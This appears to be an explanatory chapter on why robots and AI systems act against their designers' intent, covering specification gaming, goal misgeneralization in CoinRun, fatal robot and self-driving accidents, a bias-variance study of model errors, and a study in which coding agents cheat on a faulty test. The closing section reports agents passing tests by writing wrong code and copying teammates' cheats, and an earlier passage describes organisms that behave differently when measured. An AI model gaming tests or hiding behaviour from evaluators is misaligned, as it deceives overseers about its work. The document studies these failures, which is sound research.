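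In other experiments, the creatures exploited mistakes in the simulator. Some of Sims's swimmers twitched small body parts very fast, because the simulator's calculations became inaccurate at high speed and gave them free energy. The coding error was in the simulated water, and the creatures' control programs ran correctly.

A surprising solution can also be a good one. Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage, so in 2015 they searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot could not walk with all six feet off the ground the whole time. The search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This was unexpected, but nothing had malfunctioned, and scoring gaits by speed had not defeated the purpose of the search.

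Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how often such things happen. The experiments are also old, and most of the simulated creatures had very simple control programs. But newer systems have the same problem. The boat-racing program that circled for points learned by trial and error rather than evolving, and researchers have since caught language models cheating on tests.

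None of these examples requires a machine that wants a high score. The selection procedure kept Sims's tall creatures because they scored well, and they would have fallen over even if nothing had scored them. Samuel could fairly say that Sims made a mistake, but the creatures' falling was not a malfunction.

### The coin at the end of the level

A machine can also learn the wrong goal even when it is scored correctly. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns ten points and is the only way to score. A program generates new levels, so a player can't succeed by memorising one.

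The researchers trained a neural network by trial and error until it reliably reached the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places and let the network play without further training. It generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level, still avoiding the monsters. Going for the coin and going right had earned the same points in training, so the network could not learn from the score which one mattered.

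The network might also have been heading for the wall. To test this, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The character went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, so "go right" described its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

A second part of the system estimated how many points would follow from the current position. Its estimates were highest next to the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The first part had learned to go right and the second had learned to value the wall, so saying that the system had a single wrong goal oversimplifies.

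Langosco and colleagues also try to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. They compare how likely a system's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how likely the path would be if the system were following an arbitrary rule.

In a simplified version, suppose a robot on a grid takes ten steps in a straight line to a certain square and stops. If an arbitrary rule picks one of four directions in each square, the chance of this path is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. Now suppose instead that the robot is heading for one of 50 squares, all equally likely, and takes the shortest route with a probability of 0.9 at each step. The chance that it is heading for this square and takes this path is

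1/50 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.007.

The path is therefore about 7,000 times more likely if the robot has a goal. On a small grid, the researchers' full method gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a robot that went to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to a robot that got stuck when its starting position changed. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, and someone must first list the possible goals.

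The CoinRun failure was easy to prevent. Langosco and colleagues found that the network did much better if just 2% of its training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level in training was enough for the network to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a method, ACE, that learned to go for the coin without any information about points in the new levels, though it practised in them.

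These remedies depend on someone realising that the coin and its position are separate. Other tasks may also need more variety. When Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, it kept relying on the location until they had spread the cheese over quite a large area. In another maze, they trained the network to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It usually chose the gem. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, and a developer who had never considered this could not have said which choice was a mistake.

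### Testing a robot that knocks over a cup

Suppose a kitchen robot runs a learned policy with frozen weights. One of its jobs is to tip washed cups onto their sides in a rack to drain. Every morning its owner leaves a cup of coffee on the counter and comes back to find the cup on its side in a puddle.

The elbow sensor may be worn, so the arm swings too wide. A programmer may have entered the wrong width for the forearm, so the software lets the arm pass too close to things. The cup may be glass, which the network can hardly detect because it was trained only on china cups.

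The two remaining explanations are easy to confuse. The problem is misspecification if the developers' simulator gave a point for every cup on its side, including cups full of coffee. If the simulator correctly gave points only for washed cups, but the training kitchens contained no other cups, the robot may have learned the unintended goal of tipping over any cup it found.

The table gives the result to expect from each test if only one thing is wrong.

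| What is wrong | Does the arm go round a box to tip the cup? | Does a penalty for spilt coffee in training stop it? | Does adding full china cups to training stop it? | Does a new elbow sensor stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn sensor | No | No | No | Yes |
| Wrong forearm width | No | No | No | No |
| Points for any tipped cup | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Glass cup | No | No | No | No |
| No unwashed cups in training | Yes | No | Yes | No |

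The simplest test, which is not in the table, is whether the action recurs under the same conditions. If the owner puts the same cup in the same place twenty times and it falls every time, she can rule out a temporary cause, such as a burst of electrical interference, but none of the five explanations. A worn sensor can give the same wrong reading every morning, so repetition isn't proof of intent, though people may see it that way.

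The result is also hard to interpret if the cup falls only three times. A connection may be loose, or the policy may choose its movements partly at random. Avižienis and colleagues add that most of the bugs left in large, complex programs are hard to reproduce because they depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, point out that a neural network with an internal state can also respond differently to the same input at different times. The "same conditions" therefore have to include whatever the robot has stored.

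Changing the obstacles is more informative. The owner can put a cereal box between the arm and the cup, then move the cup to the windowsill. If the arm goes round the box and tips the cup in both places, an accidental collision is very unlikely. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence of an accident, because a robot that is trying to tip the cup may be too clumsy to get round the box. She can also vary the target, much as Langosco and colleagues varied the wall, to see whether the robot tips vases too.

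Lehman and colleagues describe two robot arms that seem to pass this test. In one experiment, the researchers disabled an arm's gripper so that it could not open, and expected the arm only to push a small box around. The search found a way to hit the box that forced the gripper open and made it grasp the box. In another experiment, from 1996, a bug disabled the main motor of a simulated arm. The arm still reached its targets by turning its elbow slowly away and then whipping it back, so that the whole robot swung round.

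In both cases, though, evolution produced new control programs for the disabled arm and found another way to get a high score. A fixed program written for a working arm might have failed. This fits the causal test of agency, under which the training process is often a better candidate for an agent than the frozen policy it produces. The owner should therefore run the cereal-box test before anyone retrains the robot.

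Changing the reward, by contrast, has no effect on a robot with frozen weights until the developers retrain it. They can retrain two copies in the simulator. One gets a penalty for spilt coffee and practises in the same kitchens as before. The other keeps the old reward but practises in kitchens that also contain full china cups. If the old reward gave points for every tipped cup, only the penalty will help. If the old kitchens contained no full cups, the penalty will never apply, and only the new kitchens will help.

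An easier way to tell these two explanations apart uses a distinction from Langosco and colleagues. A robot with a misspecified reward scores well when it misbehaves, while a robot with an unintended goal scores badly. The developers can therefore check how many points their simulator would have given for tipping over a full cup.

The last test is to repair one component. If a new elbow sensor stops the spills, an engineer can put the old one back and see whether the spills return. The repair has to restore the part and leave the robot's other abilities intact. Unplugging the camera would probably stop the spills too, but it would not show that the camera was faulty.

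A successful repair doesn't prove that the part malfunctioned. NASA's engineers could have saved the Mars Polar Lander by making its software ignore the signals from the unfolding legs, even though the software met its requirements. If the fault is in the score, repairing it may lead to a different problem. When Krcah fixed a score that had produced motionless towers, he got falling poles instead.

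The wrong forearm width and the glass cup give the same results throughout the table. The owner can tell them apart by trying a china cup of the same size. If the robot avoids the china cup, it probably has trouble seeing glass. Otherwise an engineer will have to check the code.

### When the tests can't settle the cause

Fernández Llorca and colleagues, mainly at the European Commission's research centre, examined how someone injured by a cleaning robot or delivery drone might prove what went wrong. They conclude that even experts with the logs, the training data and the maker's cooperation could struggle, because nobody can follow how a large network combined its inputs into a decision. A serious accident may also leave no robot to test, and an approximate reconstruction of the accident may not help. Where the training data were thin, a tiny change in the input can cause an abrupt change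 in the output, even if the network's weights are frozen.

Several things may also be wrong at once, which Avižienis and colleagues say is often the case. Suppose the kitchen robot has a worn sensor and its network fails to detect a glass cup. Replacing the sensor would stop the spills because the arm would then miss the cup by two centimetres. Using a china cup would also stop them, because the network would detect it and steer the arm away. The sensor's maker and the network's developers could therefore each run an honest test that seems to show the other's part is at fault.

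People sometimes disagree about what a robot should have done, and experiments on the robot can't show who is right. For example, if it tips over a cup of coffee that has been on the counter for two days, the owner may consider this a failure and her husband may consider it tidying up.

Testing can even make the problem harder to find. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Ofria with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and mutate. Ofria wanted to remove every mutant that copied itself faster than its parent, so he measured each new mutant in a separate test environment. Copying rates in the main population rose anyway, because he used the same inputs in every test and the organisms evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. When he varied the inputs, some organisms passed by using their faster methods only part of the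 time.

The organisms didn't have to intend deception. Ofria removed the ones that looked fast, which left the ones that were fast only when he wasn't measuring them. Developers could make the same mistake with the kitchen robot. If they retrained it every time it tipped a full cup in their laboratory, they might end up with a robot that leaves coffee alone only there. Ofria eventually solved his problem by tracking how fast the organisms copied themselves in the main population. For the robot, that would mean recording what it does in people's kitchens.

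## What do robot accidents show?

In several of the best-documented robot accidents, investigators found neither a broken part nor a bug, which suggests that robots can do things nobody wanted without malfunctioning. Many other accidents have never been thoroughly investigated, so nobody knows how common each cause is.

### Deaths in factories

In 1979, Robert Williams was fetching parts at a Ford casting plant in Michigan when the arm of a robot built for the same job struck and killed him. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) describes this as the first robot-related death in the country. The robot kept working, and nobody found his body for 30 minutes. Two years later, at a Kawasaki plant in Japan, maintenance worker Kenji Urada climbed over the fence around a robot he had come to repair. The robot still had power, and its arm pushed him into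 a neighbouring machine.

A robot arm that can't detect people makes the same movements whether or not anyone is in the way, so neither death required a fault or an intent to harm.

Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched the national records of fatal work injuries and found 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017. In 32 of them, the robot hit the victim while moving under its own power. In at least 24, someone was doing maintenance on the robot.

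A faulty robot also moves under its own power, so these figures don't show how many robots malfunctioned. The individual investigations that Layne summarises are more informative. The arm of a die-casting robot struck a worker who had entered its enclosure without switching it off. Another worker died when someone accidentally tripped a light sensor and set a robotic platform moving. A third had climbed on top of a robot to look for tools when the moulding machine began its next cycle, and a fourth was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it started up again. In each case the machine still had power, and the fatal movement seems to have been ordinary.

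The robots' programmers could probably have said where each machine would move next. This was harder for the workers, because a robot that is waiting for a signal looks the same as one that is switched off. Seventeen of the maintenance records describe the job, and in 12 of them it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Such a job can itself supply the signal. If a robot has stopped because dirt covers its sensor, wiping the sensor may start it again. Malfunctions played a part in some of these deaths, since the worker may have entered the enclosure to clear a jam, but the movement that killed the worker could still be exactly what the program specified.

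US deaths stayed fairly steady, with 19 in the first half of the period and 22 in the second, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. That suggests the risk per robot fell, although this compares American deaths with global installations.

The totals also depend on what counts as a robot. According to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*, NIOSH researchers had earlier reported 61 deaths for 1992 to 2015, 20 more than Layne found over a longer period. The official injury codes have no separate category for robots, so Layne searched the written descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and checked each case by hand. Layne warned that the result may be an undercount. Injuries are much more common than deaths. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured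 robot operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing.

### The last six seconds before the Uber crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if needed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that looks for the causes of transport accidents without assigning blame, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the car did from the car's own records.

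The software gave every object it detected a label, such as "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other". It predicted each object's path from the object's earlier positions and the usual goal for that label. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path | What the car did |
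|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Continued |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between next lane and stationary | Continued |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Continued |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Continued |
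| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Could no longer steer around her and held back from braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

Herzberg was crossing the road the whole time. The software could have detected this by comparing her positions, but it discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her label. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

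By a rough calculation, the car could still have stopped in time if its software had predicted her path correctly 2.6 seconds before impact, when it was about 50 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second. The designers had limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly it could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. It would have covered about 26 metres in that time and another 16 before stopping, for a total of about 42 metres.

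By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop in time within those limits. In such emergencies, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software didn't alert the operator during that second. Afterward, the car still didn't brake hard, because the designers had allowed hard braking only if it could prevent a collision, not to make one less severe. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

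The operator had been looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before it, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

The car's system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and the NTSB ruled out the car's mechanical condition as a factor. Misspecification best fits this case among the possible causes of an unexpected action, because the car followed rules that left out a common way of crossing the road.

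The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing one. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Someone who holds the tool view could therefore correctly say that people caused Herzberg's death, but no one could learn from Samuel's rule that what people put into a machine may be fatal.

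Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB the new version would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This supports the design explanation because changing the design reportedly corrected the failure. It is weaker evidence than an independent test, though, because Uber was assessing its own software. Uber had also changed so many things that the result doesn't show which change mattered most.

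### A driverless car and a school bus

On the morning of January 12, 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car then sent a human assistant in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

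If this preliminary account is correct, the car broke the law because it acted on a person's answer, which is almost the opposite of escaping human control. The incident resembles the component interaction accidents that Leveson describes, because the harm could have come from how the car and the assistant worked together. Waymo could program its cars to ignore an answer that conflicts with what their cameras detect, but then the assistants could not correct a car that mistook another vehicle for a school bus.

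The wrong answer explains only one incident. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* records that the agency, which regulates US road safety, opened an investigation in October 2025 in response to a media report from Atlanta. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The January incident happened after the recall, and Audacy reports that the NTSB added another from March 25 to its investigation.

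Koopman concludes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully solve the problem. Either the repair was incomplete or the behaviour has more than one cause. The January incident makes a second cause plausible, since a software update may not prevent a wrong answer from a person. The NTSB's preliminary account does not name a probable cause.

In Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer points out that none of the incidents involved a collision and says he is confident the company's cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Five other vehicles, apparently all with human drivers, passed the same bus that January morning. So people break the rule too, but a fair comparison would need to count how many stopped buses each group met and how many it passed.

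Thousands of Waymo cars run the same software, so a single gap in it can produce the same mistake in many places. After the first 19 incidents, people could reasonably predict more, but not which car would pass which bus.

### Humanoid robots that kicked people

The evidence about the humanoid robots that drew attention in 2026 is much thinner. On June 1, a robot performing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang, China, kicked a boy in the stomach. His mother said he was not seriously hurt. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports in a subheading that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended", but it names no engineer and gives no source for the quotation.

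The phrase is also ambiguous. The robot may have performed the spinning kick its programmers intended, but they presumably did not intend it to hit a child. 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026) reports that there were no barriers and that many children were watching from close by. The factories where people died usually had a fence, but the accident was otherwise much like those deaths if the kick was part of a fixed routine.

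Other explanations are possible. According to RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), the boy's parents said that staff were controlling the robot and that it wasn't autonomous. If so, someone may have given the command at the wrong moment. A faulty sensor could also have made the robot drift towards the audience before it kicked. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* records that the exact cause was not established.

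The official account is clearer for an accident at a science museum in Xiangyang in November 2025, which became widely known only the following August. A robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, knocking out four of her teeth. In 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026), local authorities say that staff were testing the robot before the show opened to the public and misjudged the safe distance. On this account, the robot did what its operators told it to do. The family repeatedly asked for the operator's qualifications and training records, but 中国新闻周刊 reports that nobody produced any.

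A malfunction is a more plausible explanation for an accident in Chengdu in February 2026, when a robot about 1.6 metres tall left its preset path during a show and knocked over an elderly spectator. But 中国新闻周刊 doesn't give the cause, which could have been a slippery floor, a bad position estimate or a mistaken command.

A video from Shaoxing, China, shows a humanoid robot kicking the remote control out of its operator's hand on September 7, 2026. He dodged a second kick and was unhurt. According to RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026), the developers blamed either a failure in the control system's feedback or a badly calibrated motion sensor.

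Either fault could cause a wild movement, because wrong measurements lead to wrong corrections. But the two faults need different repairs, and the word "or" suggests that the developers had not worked out which one it was.

They may also have been wrong about both. La7's *Robot umanoide Unitree fuori controllo, calci volanti sfiorano l'ingegnere* reports that the engineer had just started a program, and that the robot made a movement like an attack, then turned and kicked. Perhaps it was performing a fighting routine correctly while he stood too close. Sources also disagree about the robot's origin. La7 attributes it to the Chinese company Unitree, while ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) attributes it to researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

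Because the kick knocked the remote control away, viewers could easily think that the robot was trying to stop the engineer from switching it off. The developers could test this by running the same program several times with the remote control on a stand in different places. If the robot kicked in the same direction every time, the remote control was just in the way. If the robot kicked toward the remote control wherever it was placed, the developers would have to explain how the robot detected it and why it aimed there. None of the reports describes such a test.

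Some of the robots that crashed in Beijing in August probably broke down. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) lists robots that lost control, hit barriers, thrashed about or broke at the waist during preparations for a robot sports competition and a conference. It attributes the incidents to technical failures, but the summary is AI-generated and doesn't identify which parts failed. A broken waist is physical damage, but it may be either the cause of a crash or the result of one.

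### Why accident reports are weak evidence

The people who explain an accident often have a stake in the explanation. A developer may prefer to blame a sensor, because engineers can recalibrate it by the next day, while a flaw in a learned policy might affect every robot that runs it. A manufacturer may prefer to blame the operator, though either explanation can still be true. The Uber case is more convincing because outside investigators examined the records, although they depended on Uber for the data and a playback of it.

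Some videos of robots attacking people are fake. 新黄河's *宇树机器人在中国“失控打人”？* (2026) reports that an Indonesian marketing team admitted staging a clip of a Unitree robot supposedly attacking people in China. In another video, from Saratov, Russia, a robot appeared to aim a kick at a customer who had shoved it. 新京报's *俄罗斯一机器人遭顾客推搡，俄机器人飞踢顾客被质疑为摆拍* (2026) reports that viewers suspected the video was staged and that the shop had not responded.

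Genuine videos are a biased sample too. Suppose 90 robots freeze during shows and 10 kick someone. If 1% of the freezes and half of the kicks end up in widely shared videos, viewers will see more than five kicks for every freeze, although freezes were nine times as common. In Shaoxing, the engineer himself helped to spread the video, according to everyeye.it's *Cina, robot fuori controllo*, and he might not have done so if the robot had just sat down.

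A run of accidents also doesn't show that robots are becoming more dangerous. 中国新闻周刊 cites an estimate that China's robot rental market was worth about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and a forecast that it would exceed 10 billion in 2026. If the market grows that fast, the number of accidents could rise steeply even if each performance becomes safer. To calculate an accident rate, someone would also have to count the performances without accidents.

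Official injury reports are less sensational, but they often leave out the details needed to identify the cause of an accident. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, a study of severe injury reports in the United States, calls for more detailed and better structured descriptions. If an entry records only that a robot arm struck a worker, the cause could equally be a normal movement, a broken sensor or a programming mistake.

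The NTSB could rule out some explanations for the Uber crash because the car had recorded its labels, predictions and speed until impact. After an accident at a shopping centre, investigators may have only a spectator's video, which shows the robot's kick but not the command or sensor reading that came before it.

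## Do AI models fail at random or in pursuit of a goal?

Researchers can give an AI model the same task 30 times and compare the results. If the model fails in the same way every time, it may be pursuing a goal that its developers did not intend. That explanation seems less likely if the model fails differently each time.

The difference matters for robots because general-purpose language models now plan robots' tasks and sometimes control their arms. A factory manager can prepare for random failures by allowing for a certain number of mishandled brackets per shift. It is harder to prepare for a robot that pursues a goal nobody wanted, since it may get around the safeguards meant to stop it.

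### Bias and variance

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic's fellows programme, examines which kind of failure dominates as models become more capable and their tasks harder. The title refers to an earlier suggestion by team member Jascha Sohl-Dickstein that more intelligent entities tend to be more of a "hot mess", meaning that a single goal explains less of what they do.

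The researchers divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers to the same question differ from that average. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence":

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error.

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time. The closer the value is to 1, the more the model's results vary between attempts.

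Suppose a robot should put a parcel in bin A, but could also put it in B, C or D. We can write each attempt as four numbers, with a 1 for the bin the robot used and a 0 for each of the others, so the correct result is (1, 0, 0, 0). The error, called the Brier score, is the sum of the squared differences from the correct result, so any wrong bin gives 1 + 1 = 2. Hägele and colleagues measured error in three ways, including the Brier score, and got similar results.

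One robot always picks bin B. Its average result is (0, 1, 0, 0), so bias² is 2. Its attempts never differ from the average, so the variance and error-incoherence are both 0.

Another robot never picks A and picks B, C and D equally often. Its average result is (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓), so

bias² = 1² + 3 × (⅓)² = 1.33

variance = (⅔)² + 2 × (⅓)² = 0.67.

The total error is still 2, but the error-incoherence is now 0.67 ÷ 2 = 0.33. The robot chooses its wrong bin at random, but it is consistent in never using bin A, which is why the figure may seem low.

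### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested models current in the summer of 2025: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly released Qwen3 family. The models answered multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, worked on 500 software problems, and answered questions about topics such as their own survival. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each question or problem.

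On all these tasks, the models' errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In an extreme example, which the researchers picked for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two options on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

The effect of a model's size was less consistent. In the Qwen3 family, tested up to 32 billion weights, the errors of larger models were less incoherent than those of smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. It also tended to rise with size on the hardest questions in Google's Gemma 3 family, but not in Meta's Llama 3 family. Larger models answered more questions correctly throughout. The length of a model's reasoning predicted its error-incoherence better than its size did.

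Size had a clearer effect on very small models that the researchers trained themselves, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights. These models learned to copy a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical surface step by step. As the models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

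This experiment is easy to interpret because the researchers controlled everything in it. But the models were trained only on examples of a program pursuing the correct objective, so they had little opportunity to learn a different one. A robot trained in kitchens where every cup needs tipping over has much more opportunity to learn a different objective.

The paper also includes a small survey by Sohl-Dickstein. Five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower for coherence. However, a government has many more goals than a jellyfish, so it may seem less coherent even if it pursues each of its goals well.

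In their summary, Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like AIs coherently pursuing goals they weren't trained to pursue. They give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down. They still expect models to pursue badly chosen goals that developers trained them to pursue, and think their results make research on this problem, known as misspecification, relatively more important.

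### Bias without a goal, and a goal with variance

Bias is weak evidence of a goal. If a worn sensor makes a robot arm put every box too far left, its error is almost entirely bias, but the arm has no goal of putting them there. Likewise, a language model that gives the same wrong answer to a physics question every time may simply have learned something false. The network that ran past the coin in CoinRun also failed consistently, but the failures alone didn't show what it was heading for.

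A model can also have a high error-incoherence when all its mistakes serve the same goal. Suppose two more robots put the parcel in the correct bin nine times out of ten. Whenever the first robot fails, it uses bin B, perhaps because B is closer and lets it finish sooner. The second robot's failures are spread evenly over B, C and D.

| Robot | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
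| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C or D equally often | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise B, C or D | 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.187 | 0.93 |

The two mostly correct robots have almost the same error-incoherence, although only one of them makes one particular mistake more often than others. The formula counts nearly all of a rare error as variance because the error differs from what the robot usually does. A robot that sabotaged one delivery in ten, always in the same way and for the same purpose, would therefore score about 0.90 if nothing about the task predicted which delivery it would sabotage.

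The result also depends on whether researchers record movements or outcomes. A kitchen robot might knock over a cup of coffee with its left hand one day and its right elbow the next. Its movements vary, but the outcome is the same. Agents differ from clockwork toys partly because they can reach the same outcome in different ways, so variable movements are not evidence against a goal.

We also can't tell from a high error-incoherence how large the systematic error is. Suppose an old robot has a bias² of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, while its replacement has 0.02 and 0.06. The error-incoherence rises from 0.25 to 0.75, although the new robot has less of both kinds of error. If both of the new robot's numbers were ten times larger, its error-incoherence would still be 0.75, but its bias² would be 0.20, not far below the old robot's 0.30.

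Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is relative and that a model can make fewer errors while those errors become more incoherent. The revised paper's term, "error-incoherence", makes clear that the measure describes only a model's errors. They also accept that they need tasks with a well-defined correct result, which limits what they can measure about open-ended or hidden goals. This limitation is serious here because people worry most about hidden goals.

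The measure also doesn't account for how much harm an error causes. A household robot might leave a spoon in a random place every day and unlock the front door for a burglar once a year. Most of its errors would be random, but unlocking the door would do much more harm.

### Does longer reasoning make errors more random?

Models reason for longer on harder questions, so the main result might only show that they are less consistent when a question is hard. To test this, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, separating those with less reasoning than the median from those with more. Errors were substantially more incoherent in the longer attempts, though accuracy was similar in the two groups. Question difficulty can't explain this difference, because the question was the same.

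This still doesn't show that longer reasoning causes inconsistent errors. A model might reason for longer on attempts where it is already confused. Some questions might also have one wrong answer that a short argument can support and several that need a longer one. Longer attempts at those questions would then produce more varied mistakes, even if the model reasoned equally well in short and long attempts.

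Another of the team's experiments counts against the idea that longer reasoning by itself makes errors more random. When the team gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The companies don't publish how these budgets work, so it is hard to say why. Hägele and colleagues suspect that the models got better at detecting and correcting their mistakes.

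Unusually long reasoning is therefore probably a warning sign rather than a cause, and robots could use that sign. If a robot that normally takes ten seconds to plan how to clear a table has been planning for two minutes, it might be sensible for it to ask someone before picking up the wine glasses.

Combining several attempts also helps. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, while the bias stayed the same. A robot could similarly make several plans and follow the one that most of them agree on, but it would have to do this before it moves, because it can't undo mistakes such as dropping a wine glass. Averaging wouldn't help a robot that always chose the wrong bin, because all its plans would contain the same mistake.

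Inconsistent errors are also hard to interpret because they can have very different causes. Suppose a woman tells a cooking robot that her son is allergic to peanuts, but on some evenings it still puts peanut sauce in his noodles. The model that plans the robot's actions may have lost track of the warning among later events. It may have kept track of the warning but failed to check what was in the sauce. Or it may have taken both the allergy and the peanuts in the sauce into account and decided that a spoonful would do no harm.

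The measure counts all three causes as variance, but they need different remedies. If repeating the warning just before the robot adds the sauce prevents the mistake, the robot had probably lost track of it. If showing it the label prevents the mistake, it probably hadn't checked. If it still adds the sauce after both, its judgement is at fault, which is the most worrying of the three explanations.

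### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Some recent evidence points towards more systematic misbehaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave programming problems to AI agents (language models that could read and write files, run tests and submit code). Each problem included one faulty test that checked for a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer.

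The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it took part in. Vaid preregistered the design of each experiment and predictions for its results. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which produced all the results in this table. These results come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
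|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| A record of teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Agents also cheated without an example to copy. In teams that shared a record of their work, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record and no such sentence.

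Other models responded less strongly, or not at all. With one accepted cheat in the record, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, compared with 9% without it. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 58% and 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so which models resist may depend on the setting.

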